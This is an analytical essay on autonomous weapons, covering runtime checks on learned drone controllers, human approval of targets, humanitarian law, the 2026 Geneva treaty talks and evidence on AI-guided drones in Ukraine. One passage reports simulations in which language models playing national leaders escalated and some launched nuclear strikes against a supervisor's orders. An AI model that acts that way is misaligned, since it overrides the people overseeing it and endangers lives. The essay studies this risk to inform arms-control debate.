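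All of these experiments measure steering, which favors the monitor. A docking spacecraft that crashes has failed at its task, so a monitor that prevents crashes helps it succeed. A fixed check on firing lacks this advantage, because each time it stops a good attack, the weapon fails to do what its users bought it for. The experiments support the claim that a monitor need not slow or confuse a learned controller, but they don't measure how many good attacks a particular rule would block.

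### What machine learning does before firing

How much an interlock reduces a weapon's usefulness also depends on how much the learned component can still do. Engineers who favour confinement argue that most of the work comes before firing, in searching hours of video, sorting vehicles from clutter, and navigating without satellite signals, none of which requires permission to fire.

Danylo Tsvok, the Ukrainian official who denies that full autonomy is the aim, told Associated Press in 2026 that "it's about being efficient on the battlefield". In the same interview he spoke of automating "parts of the kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Hunder reports in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* that Ukraine already uses AI to fly drones at targets, help plan operations and analyse data on Russian missile attacks. Tsvok's larger aim is a single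 system that takes in data from the whole 1,200-kilometre front and recommends actions to human commanders. A Ukrainian air defence commander worries that Russia's use of AI to plan strikes on cities could greatly shorten the preparation for each one.

Tsvok told Hunder that Ukraine's principle is that a human takes part in combat decisions, but that AI systems could eventually become faster than those humans, who would then slow things down. This is an argument against requiring an operator's consent, but a much weaker one against a rule that takes under a millisecond to run.

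Figures for search, sorting and navigation are scarce, and the best available number is for steering. Azhnyuk claims that terminal guidance raised one brigade's success rate from 20 to 71 per cent. If that is right, the same number of drones would score about 3.6 times as many hits, with a person still choosing every target, and even a perfect weapon would score only about 1.4 times as many again. But the success rate leaves out attacks that never began because no pilot was free or no link reached the target, and his case for full autonomy is strongest for those attacks.

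His own account of pilots' time suggests that confinement could recover many of them. If software flew the half-hour he describes and found the target, and the pilot spent one minute confirming it, the same pilot could handle up to 30 attacks in the time one takes now. This assumes that the link holds for that minute and that the software finds targets well enough to be worth a pilot's attention. Most of the saving comes from automating the flying and searching, so removing the pilot's approval as well would save only one more minute per attack.

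### No equation for a valid target

The main objection is that "a valid target", unlike a flight boundary, cannot be written as an equation. Hobbs and colleagues express safety as inequalities over quantities that instruments measure. For example, the requirement that two aircraft in formation stay at least 30 metres apart takes one line of algebra. No instrument measures whether a vehicle is a tank, and a check that took the answer from a neural network would no longer confine that network. It is even harder to determine whether the soldier beside the tank is trying to surrender. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each application. Nobody knows how to write the most important part of that rule for a weapon that searches for vehicles among civilian traffic.

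Defenders of fixed checks can argue that a check is worth having even if it stops only some wrongful requests to fire. Suppose a network wrongly asks to fire in a fraction p of cases, and the check passes a fraction q of those requests. The rate of wrongful engagements is then p × q. If p is one in 100 and q is one in 20, the rate is one in 2,000. Testers would need about 6,000 trials without a mistake to demonstrate that rate directly, but only about 300 to show that the network errs less than once in 100. They could estimate q separately, from maps and records of who travels where.

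Fixed checks block a smaller share of mistaken requests to fire in some places than in others. Ambulances drive towards the fighting, so they are likely to be inside the permitted area and moving at permitted speeds. In a village where troops and residents share the same road, nearly every mistaken request might pass the check.

Some rules limit the damage without recognising a target. A turret that can fire only four bursts before a person resets it can make at most four mistakes in that time, whatever its network outputs. In other settings, a system can distinguish targets from other objects mostly by a measurable quantity, such as the speed of a ballistic missile.

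A more ambitious approach is to base the check on a second, different method of detection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception, the part of a system that interprets what its sensors detect. The rationale for such designs is that different algorithms or kinds of sensor share fewer faults than two copies of the same network. This suits a self-driving car, because a plain algorithm can often detect an obstacle without identifying it, but a weapon has to identify its target. A heat or radar measurement might confirm that an object is large, metallic and warm, which rules out a haystack and perhaps an inflatable tank, but not a bus.

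Lawyers have also begun to work on this problem. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that computers check an AI agent's acts against legal rules as it acts, and their definition of an agent includes autonomous weapons. A military mission plan could be written as such a set of rules. But they, too, separate deterministic clauses, which a machine can compute, from clauses that call for "semantic evaluation". An authorised time window is deterministic, but deciding who counts as a "civilian" surely requires semantic evaluation.

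Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to add to confidence in the primary controller, not to substitute for that confidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise treats it as a complement to testing and verification.

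## The case for giving up attacks that no person has approved

A fixed check cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, and a learned component sometimes gets it wrong. Some people conclude that neither should make the final decision to attack. They say that a drone that loses its link before anyone has approved its target should not attack, even if the object below is probably a tank. They accept that some tanks will escape as a result.

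The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, leans toward giving up attacks that no person has approved, as do campaign groups and many governments. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). But the ICRC's position is less strict than a full ban on such attacks, because it would let some weapons fire without approval for each shot.

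### Judgments the law expects from people

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, puts duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks. Under the rule of distinction, they may aim only at fighters and military objects. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if they should expect harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military gain. The rule of precaution requires them to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians where they can, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

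Proportionality is the hardest of these to automate. Suppose a tank stands outside a clinic, and a drone's neural network recognises both correctly. Whether anyone may attack the tank still depends on what destroying it would achieve at the time. Destroying it would achieve much more if it is covering an assault on a village than if it has broken down. The drone's camera cannot supply that information. An officer who has it must still weigh patients' lives against a military advantage, and no formula converts one into the other.

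The law does not expressly require a person to approve each target at the last minute, however. A commander may judge in advance that a stretch of road will carry only military traffic for the next hour, and release a weapon to hunt there. How good that judgment is depends on how much can change afterwards. If civilian vehicles turn up at random, on average λ times an hour, the chance that at least one appears during a search of t hours is

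1 − e^(−λt)

If one such vehicle appears every ten hours on average, the chance of encountering one is under 2 per cent in a ten-minute search and about 45 per cent in a six-hour one. An operator who looks at the vehicle just before the strike does not have to guess. The legal argument is therefore strong against weapons that roam widely for hours, but weaker against one that searches a single field for a few minutes.

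### Someone to answer for the attack

Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) states the second argument in its title. Suppose a jammed drone mistakes a bus for a tank and attacks it. The operator never saw the bus, the commander had test results in which such mistakes were rare, and the engineers have since retrained the network. To convict any of them of a war crime, prosecutors would usually have to prove intent or knowledge, which would be hard here. If an operator had approved the target, investigators could ask who approved it, what picture they had and how long they looked at it.

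The usual answer is that the commander who launched the weapon remains responsible. The expert group that reported in September 2026 agreed that responsibility for using autonomous weapons cannot pass to a machine, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news article. But assigning responsibility does not give a court the evidence to convict. A fixed check that keeps a log would help by recording who drew the permitted area and when, but the log would show only that someone approved a rule. If an ambulance later drove into the area, the person who drew the boundary might have done nothing wrong.

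In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States argued instead that the most important issue is whether people "can rely on the weapon systems to select and engage targets". On this view, a reliable weapon does not need a person to approve each target. Someone who thinks that people should make that judgment themselves would object even if the weapon never made a mistake.

### Escalation at machine speed

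In a crisis between two navies, an automatic gun on one ship could mistake a patrol aircraft for a missile and shoot it down. Automatic launchers on the other side could detect the shot and fire back, and the first ship's launchers could then return fire. If each response took ten seconds, the launchers would fire six times in the minute an officer might need to find out why the first gun had fired.

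Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that the speed, autonomy and possible unpredictability of military AI could escalate conflicts in ways that traditional deterrence may not handle. They base this on simulations. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five language models played national decision-makers, choosing moves that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, while another model worked out the consequences. All five showed statistically significant escalation at the start, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful moves were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

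The experiments are weak evidence about drones and ship guns because these models were choosing a country's strategy, which a network that spots vehicles from a drone does not do. The navies' example rests on the simpler reasoning that two automatic systems can respond to each other before anyone understands what is happening. That risk matters most in a crisis that has not yet become a war, and less in Ukraine, where the armies are already fighting at full scale.

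Fixed checks don't slow such an exchange by themselves, because they run almost instantly. Limiting how many shots the weapon can fire before a person must reset it would help more, though it could leave a ship defenceless against a real attack.

### What the Red Cross would ban and what it would restrict

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people directly or behave unpredictably, and restricts all others. Its 2021 position proposes limits on the kinds of object these other weapons may attack and on the duration, area and scale of their use. The ICRC also suggests confining them to places without civilians, and wants a person to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

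The first ban would cover a sentry gun that fires at soldiers by itself, however accurate it is and whether a neural network or a simple motion sensor triggers it. The ICRC supports this ban partly because it objects on ethical grounds to leaving a decision about a person's life to sensors and software, and better software does not remove that objection.

Missile defences would usually be legal under this scheme because they target objects rather than people. The ICRC's 2021 position describes ship and base defences as autonomous weapons that armed forces already use under tight constraints. If such defences behaved predictably and their users respected the limits, they could keep firing without approval for each shot, so a ship's crew could still defend itself when there was no time for a person to decide.

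The hardest case is a jammed drone that searches for tanks. A tank is an object too, even with a crew inside, so the ban on targeting people need not apply. Fixed checks could enforce limits on time and area. But a person cannot supervise the drone or switch it off once jamming has cut the link, so a strict reading of the ICRC's restrictions would keep it from attacking a target that nobody had approved. If its users could not foresee what its network would treat as a tank, the ban on unpredictable weapons would rule the drone out altogether.

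### Which states want a treaty

The number of countries in favour depends on the question asked. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, counted 130 countries that had expressed support for a binding instrument and over 70 that were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the weapons convention's members to move to negotiations, though a vote in favour does not commit a government to any particular ban. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, 日本時事新聞 reports.

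The American objections have changed somewhat. In 2023, a State Department spokesman said it was too early to negotiate because countries disagreed about which weapons they meant and even what the problem was (Breaking Defense, 2023). That argument is less persuasive now that the expert group has agreed on the basic elements of a definition.

In a paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued instead for a non-binding document, which governments could apply at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise as technology changed. It added that well-used autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about changing technology is not decisive, because a treaty could define autonomous weapons by what they do, as the United States already does to keep its own definition from going out of date.

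Two other difficulties are more serious. First, a treaty binds only the countries that join it. Japan's government said in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and stressed that the countries with the most advanced technology must take part. Second, compliance is hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors once measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, but they know of no comparable way to check what an AI system will do. A drone that waits for a person's approval may look the same as one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other.

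### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva on 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. In January, Human Rights Watch had urged governments to aim for a negotiating mandate at the conference (*Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2026). By the conference's mid-point, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

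They did not get their mandate. The final document, in the adopted version posted by the UN's disarmament office, requires the expert group to produce an instrument by consensus and leaves the instrument's legal status open. The table compares this decision with the main proposals, using figures that 日本時事新聞 took from the conference papers.

| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
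|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision | Instrument of open legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

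The group is to set out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how to put it into practice, and to consider whether the law needs further development. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group is now writing a text, whereas its previous task was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in UN, 2025). It next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027.

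The conference also endorsed the elements that the group had agreed in September. These call for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of an operation, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. Their description of a lethal autonomous weapon excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing, so it probably wouldn't cover a drone that finishes an attack on a tank its operator has marked. The ICRC complained that the group had confirmed general principles without agreeing on any prohibitions or restrictions, and that a widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons had been dropped.

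*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate was weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, delegates were considering a mandate for the group to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the wording fits the final text. The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

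ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Because the convention works by consensus, any one member can block a protocol in 2028 as well. Løvold thinks governments serious about a treaty must now negotiate it elsewhere. They could then proceed without Russia or the United States, but neither would have to obey the treaty.

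### A country fighting for survival

Azhnyuk replies, with his example of the wolf in the forest, that a country must survive before it can worry about ethics. Andrew Hoskins, the Edinburgh professor who doubts that human approval means much, told UNITED24 Media something similar: "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." He added that humanitarian law will always clash with that to some extent.

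Supporters of the third position can answer that the laws of war are meant to apply even when a country fears losing. A losing army still may not attack civilians deliberately, and survival is not a general excuse for breaking existing rules. However, the International Court of Justice could not decide in 1996 whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake, and no treaty yet forbids attacks merely because no person approved them.

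They can also dispute how much an army would lose. It gives up only those attacks in which the link fails before anyone has marked a target and the weapon would have succeeded alone. In an invented case, 200 of 1,000 drone flights lose contact too early. If the drones would have hit a proper target in 30 per cent of those 200 flights and something they should not in 2 per cent, the army gives up 60 hits and avoids four wrongful engagements. It would give up far more hits if many more drones lost contact early or if the neural network were much better.

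A third answer is that if one side fields such weapons, the other will copy them, and both will lose more soldiers and civilians. This is a good argument for a treaty that both sides keep, but a much weaker one for Ukraine giving them up alone, since Russia has refused even to negotiate and could field the weapons anyway. The argument from survival is hardest to answer where the enemy accepts no limits and enough attacks would be lost to affect the war. But Ukraine's official rules still require people to verify targets.

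### Whether human approval is already an illusion

Hoskins also argues that approval has little value, because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. Everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the AI and is right, he says, but an operator who disagrees and later proves to have been right changes nothing in the end. If so, an army that insists on approval is giving up attacks to preserve a formality.

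His second case leaves out the people on the ground. If the AI proposes a bus as a target and the operator refuses, the passengers live, even if the operator gets no credit. The pressure he describes is still real, because an operator who wrongly rejects a tank may have to explain it to a commander, while one who approves a mistaken target can blame the software.

The value of human approval depends on how often operators catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose a network requests 100 wrongful attacks and the operator rejects 30. That is poor supervision, but it prevents 30 wrongful engagements that an operator who approved every request would allow. An army could measure this rate in exercises by mixing false targets in with real ones, much as airport security tests baggage screeners with images of weapons. It would also need to count the legitimate attacks that operators rejected.

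If the rate were close to zero, Hoskins would be right about that system, but it would not follow that the software should decide alone. The army could give operators more time, fewer requests and the raw picture instead of a red box, and the September elements call for safeguards against trusting machines too readily. If none of that worked, approval would no longer be a reason to trust the weapon even when its link was intact, and a consistent supporter of the third position would have to give up those attacks too.

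## Jammed drones in Ukraine whose target a person chose

With most of the AI-guided drones that Ukrainian pilots and makers describe in public, a pilot picks the target and software flies the last few hundred metres, even if the radio link fails. The pilot has approved the attack before the link is lost. If such drones already recover most of the attacks that jamming used to spoil, machine learning is useful for steering alone, and the case for letting it make the firing decision has to rest on the attacks that jamming still spoils.

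### From the pilot's mark to the strike

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small drone made by Yaroslav Azhnyuk's company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew it towards a car that an employee was driving and selected the car as the target. When a red flash showed that the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone followed the car by itself. Its onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres. The head of the test team told NPR that people select the targets, and presented this as a safeguard.

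CSIS, which saw a demonstration of the company's guidance module, reports that one algorithm follows the target's movement, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the target's outline as it moves. The network has to locate the marked object, but not judge whether anyone should attack it.

This design works against a jammer only if the pilot can mark the target from outside the jammer's range. Suppose the jammer reaches 300 metres, the upper figure CSIS gives for portable sets, and the drone approaches at 100 kilometres an hour, or about 28 metres per second. If the drone can lock on from 500 metres, the pilot has about seven seconds to mark the target before the link fails. Locking on from 400 metres leaves less than four seconds, and from one kilometre about 25. The distance at which the pilot can make out a vehicle on camera therefore limits how carefully the pilot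 can look before consenting.

CSIS puts that distance at one kilometre on average in combat, but a Ukrainian developer quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard explains in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that detection becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels wide, and that good sensors, especially thermal ones, are expensive. A better camera gives the pilot more time to tell a tank from a bus and also improves the software's aim.

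The link can also fail long before the target comes into view. The Institute for the Study of War cites the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who said in the summer of 2024 that Russia was jamming along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected to drones after takeoff. A plain FPV drone that loses its link to the pilot falls or flies straight on. CSIS describes a system that can hold the drone's height, speed and direction through the jammed area. The pilot can then take over again on the far side and look for a target, so the software doesn't choose the target in this case either.

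Tracking software sometimes switches to an object the pilot never marked. According to the Institute for the Study of War, footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone with a similar lock-on function, lock on to an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Once jamming has cut the link, the pilot cannot see or correct such a mistake.

### How a forecast became a hit rate

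The most commonly quoted hit rate for AI-guided drones, 80 per cent, is a prediction of what they could achieve. Reuters reported it in July 2024 from an interview with Max Makarchuk, who led work on AI at Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence start-ups. Makarchuk said that most FPV units were hitting their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 per cent, and that hit rates were falling because of jamming.

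In October, *U.S. Based AI Firm Helps Ukraine Identify Russian Targets* (2024), an item on a defence news site, reported the forecast as an achievement. It said that Ukrainian drones had raised their hit rate from 50 to 80 per cent, and credited a scouting drone that recognises soldiers and vehicles. In November, Reuters' *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* correctly gave the number as a forecast, but attributed it only to "a Ukrainian official".

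CSIS got similar numbers from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. Front-line operators said that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even very skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50 per cent. CSIS says autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. Their agreement is some evidence, because some of them had used the drones, but the figures don't come from a count of flights, and people in the same small industry may have heard them from each other.

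CSIS's arithmetic is also imprecise. It concludes that guided strikes are three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a rise from 20 to 70 per cent, but a rise from 10 to 80 would be eightfold. For a very skilled pilot, the gain might be less than double. CSIS also reports that one or two guided drones can do the work of eight or nine ordinary ones. This follows from the same success rates, so it is not separate evidence. At a 12 per cent success rate, a unit needs about eight drones on average for one success, and at 75 per cent it needs 1.3.

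The operators CSIS interviewed speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily in a spot where the hit would destroy it.

### What units have counted

Hit counts from combat are rare. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* summarises two that the French newspaper Le Monde obtained from users of the TFL-1, a terminal guidance module made by The Fourth Law. In one unit's trials, the first ten launches all hit their targets, including some in places the pilot's signal could not reach. The Nemesis brigade, fighting between Zaporizhzhia and Pokrovske, bought 100 modules, and one of its pilots said roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded.

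Both samples are small. Ten hits in ten are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 74 per cent, and ten in 20 with anything from about 27 to 73 per cent. Still, the Nemesis result would be unlikely if the forecast were right, because drones that hit 80 per cent of the time would score 12 or fewer hits in 20 only about 3 per cent of the time. The brigade may have done better after its pilots had more practice.

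The table lists these counts alongside the estimates and the makers' own claims. The Fourth Law announced in September 2025 that its modules had made strikes two to four times as effective (Hubina, 2025, *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*). Azhnyuk's later figure for one brigade, a rise from 20 to 71 per cent, is within that range.

| Who gave the figure | Without guidance | With guidance | What it rests on |
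|---|---|---|---|
| Makarchuk, Brave1 | 30–50%, new pilots as low as 10% | About 80% | Forecast |
| CSIS's interviewees | 10–20% | 70–80% | Estimates |
| The Fourth Law | Not given | Two to four times as effective | Maker's claim |
| Azhnyuk, for one brigade | 20% | 71% | Maker's claim |
| A front-line unit | Not given | 10 of 10 | Trial launches |
| Nemesis brigade | Not given | About half of 20 | Pilot's report from combat |

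The two counts by users have no baseline, so we can't tell from them how much the module helped. The Nemesis pilots, who hit half their targets with it, would probably have hit far fewer without it, because units tend to save guided drones for places where ordinary ones fail. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot from the 58th Brigade described a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank, and said there was "absolutely no way" to hit it without the extra guidance. The brigade's commander also endorsed the TFL-1, especially for "special missions", in Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*, but gave no numbers.

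Jamming makes hits harder to count because it cuts off the drone's video before impact. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian maker of guidance software, told Reuters in 2024 that the company could not always confirm strikes visually. Vovchuk said three tanks were definitely destroyed, along with a lot of logistics targets. Suppose a unit makes 100 attacks, confirms 40 hits and 20 misses, and never learns the outcome of the other 40. It could report a success rate of 40 per cent if it counts the unknowns as misses, 67 per cent if it leaves them out, or 80 per cent if it counts them as hits. None of the published figures comes with an explanation of which method the unit used.

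Some people who work with the technology rate it much lower than its sellers do. The developer who complained about FPV cameras had tested machine vision for almost two years, and in May 2025 he still called it "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used at the front. It had trouble following moving targets, though it normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly further. By July 2026 the journalist David Axe, who writes Trench Art, judged that AI terminal guidance had largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jakub Jajcay, the Slovak volunteer. The developer and Axe may both have been right, because the software changed a lot in the 14 months between their assessments.

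On the evidence so far, terminal guidance probably at least doubles an average pilot's success rate under heavy jamming, though a rate of 80 per cent is closer to a good result than a typical one. All of that gain comes from steering, and the software did not choose the target in any of these cases.

There is also some evidence that software is worse at choosing targets than people are. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that during trials at the front, the software often missed things a sharp-eyed pilot would notice, although its developers had trained it on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. The officer expected it to improve with time. An engineer quoted by Velhan says that without advanced optics, recognising soldiers on foot with confidence is extremely difficult. Following an object that somebody has already pointed out is easier than finding one,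 so an army can learn little about how well software finds targets from how well it follows them.

### How common the guided drones are

These drones were rare in 2024. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, out of nearly two million, or about one in 200. NORDA Dynamics had sold just over 15,000 units of its software by November 2024, when Ukraine said it could make four million drones a year. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War still found no large-scale use of these drones by either side.

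Use has grown quickly since then, though none of these accounts gives a current total. About 20 brigades were using the TFL-1 when Le Monde's report appeared, and by October 2026 NPR reported that dozens of units were flying the drone built around it. In September 2025 The Fourth Law and the drone maker Vyriy began mass production of a model with the module already fitted. DroneXL (2026) reports a further deal in July 2026 that put the module in a certified drone from one of the country's biggest FPV producers. It also says last-mile targeting was already standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet in October 2025. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Institute for the Study of War's assessment four months earlier, unless "standard" means that most units had some drones with the guidance, not that most drones had it. The Fourth Law says it designed the TFL-1 with the goal of producing hundreds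 of thousands a month.

The TFL-1's price of $50 to $100 helps to explain the growth. If a drone costs $500, the upper end of Azhnyuk's range, and one in five hits its target, each hit costs $2,500. Adding a $100 module raises the drone's price to $600, but if half the drones then hit, each hit costs $1,200. The module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate from 20 per cent to just over 24. An army with little money therefore has a strong reason to buy the steering module, whatever it thinks about letting software decide to attack.

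Russia's Tyuvik drones, which went into serial production in May 2025, also strike by themselves after an operator has chosen the target, according to their developers. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Russian operators still had to set the target, and that automatic decision-making was "still missing" on the battlefield. Ifri, a French research institute, likewise concludes that AI in this war has mainly sped up data processing, target identification and navigation while people keep control of lethal decisions. Some drones on both sides, however, reportedly select targets after launch.

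### Hornet and the missing account of the human role

The largest reported use of AI guidance involves the Hornet, a bigger, fixed-wing attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, makes the drone. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or over 100 a day. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

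These "middle strike" drones attack Russian supply lines well behind the front. Zelenskyy said in May 2026 that Ukraine had quadrupled its strikes beyond 20 kilometres between February and April, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). The campaign against supply convoys dates to the same spring, according to Trench Art, which suggests that AI-assisted middle-strike drones may prove decisive, while AI-guided FPVs were only helpful.

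Defenders of operator consent cannot count Hornet as more proof that steering is enough, because it is unclear whether a person approves its targets. Janes's reference work describes an optical system for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". A weapon that does all of that without a person's approval is an autonomous weapon by the American definition. But the phrase describes what the equipment can do, not how Ukrainian crews use it. "AI guidance and targeting" could mean that a pilot marks a lorry and the drone follows it, that the software picks out a lorry and the pilot confirms it, or that the drone attacks without anyone checking the target.

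Other accounts leave it unclear whether a person chooses the target. Euromaidan Press (2026) cites the Ukrainian defence ministry's description of middle-strike drones in general, which switch from manual guidance to autonomous control for the final approach. That sounds as if a pilot marks the target and the software then steers the drone to it. But the ministry also says that the software analyses live video during the approach to identify military equipment, which would hardly be necessary if a pilot had already marked the target, except perhaps to find it again. Modern Ghana says only that Hornet can "apparently" pilot itself over occupied territory. Le Grand Continent's *Depuis plus d'un an, l'armée ukrainienne teste en condition réelle des drones* (2026), a French article on Schmidt's project, mentions several thousand trials in which drones identified targets at the front and then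 struck them, but doesn't make clear who approved the strikes.

A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most of the Ukrainian drones fly pre-programmed routes by themselves, while some, aimed at high-value targets, remain under active control. The source is anonymous and speaks for Ukraine's enemy, so the claim is weak evidence, and following a programmed route is not the same as choosing a target. If the claim is accurate, though, people are most involved in strikes on the most valuable targets, perhaps because good links are scarce and the army reserves them for those strikes.

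Distance makes it harder for a person to approve a strike live. By the rule of thumb for radio over flat ground, a drone 200 kilometres from a three-metre-high antenna would have to fly above roughly two kilometres to stay in contact. At lower altitudes it needs a relay or a satellite. So an army could have a person approve every Hornet strike only if it maintained a link deep into enemy territory, and the published reports do not establish whether Ukraine does so. Without that information, Hornet is evidence that learned software is useful at scale under jamming, but not of how much of that usefulness comes from having the software make the firing decision.

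### Cable, new frequencies and relays

Software is only one answer to jamming, and it may not be the most widely used. Fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard was using in September 2026, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. The cable keeps the video feed intact, so the pilot can see the target clearly and turn away at any point before impact. For a supporter of operator consent, this is better than terminal guidance, which leaves the pilot blind in the last seconds.

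The Institute for the Study of War reports that both armies turned to drones controlled by fibre-optic cable when machine vision fell short of their expectations in 2024 and early 2025. Russia did so first, and according to the Atlantic Council, its fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's hold on part of Russia's Kursk region unsustainable. Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025, and Ukraine then hurried to catch up. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that Ukraine's military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through its procurement agency in 2025, or about 31,000 a month. It received more than 92 per cent of that number in under four months of 2026, or around 86,000 a month.

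An officer in the National Guard's Khartiia unit said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (January 2026) that direct state deliveries met at most a third of units' needs. At the price Azhnyuk gave in spring 2026, 20 kilometres of fibre cost more than six times as much as the most expensive TFL-1.

Carrying the spool of cable also makes the drone larger, heavier and slower, and so easier to shoot down with small arms, an analyst told CEPA, an American think tank. Soldiers in the same article complain about limited range and long preparation. Range has grown, however. A Ukrainian drone operator in the Kharkiv region told Gwara Media (2026) that Russian spools there had gone from 20 or 30 kilometres to 50, and that 90 per cent of Russian attack drones in the area now used fibre. A 50-kilometre cable is long enough for most fighting near the front, but it cannot reach a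 convoy 150 kilometres behind it.

A cheaper defense against jamming is to move the radio to another frequency band, which can work until the enemy's jammers follow. The American company Skydio's X2 reconnaissance drone used fixed frequencies, and it failed under Russian jamming and lost its reputation with Ukrainian troops. After more than 30 visits to Ukraine, the company had a successor that could resist jamming. CSIS reports that another American drone, the V-BAT, got through a trial in Ukraine with seven powerful jammers running at once. But these advantages tend to be temporary. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes an intense cat-and-mouse game in which operators exploit momentary gaps in the jamming. An attack that has to wait for a gap may come too late to hit a moving target.

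Relays help more with hills and distance than with jamming. One drone stays high and passes the signal to another that has dropped behind a ridge. CSIS considers relays a partial solution, because they are not always available or reliable when the battlefield changes quickly. Gosselin-Malo reports that unmanned motherships, which carry small drones towards their targets, are also becoming more common. They save the small drone's battery, but a pilot far behind still needs a connection to see its camera feed.

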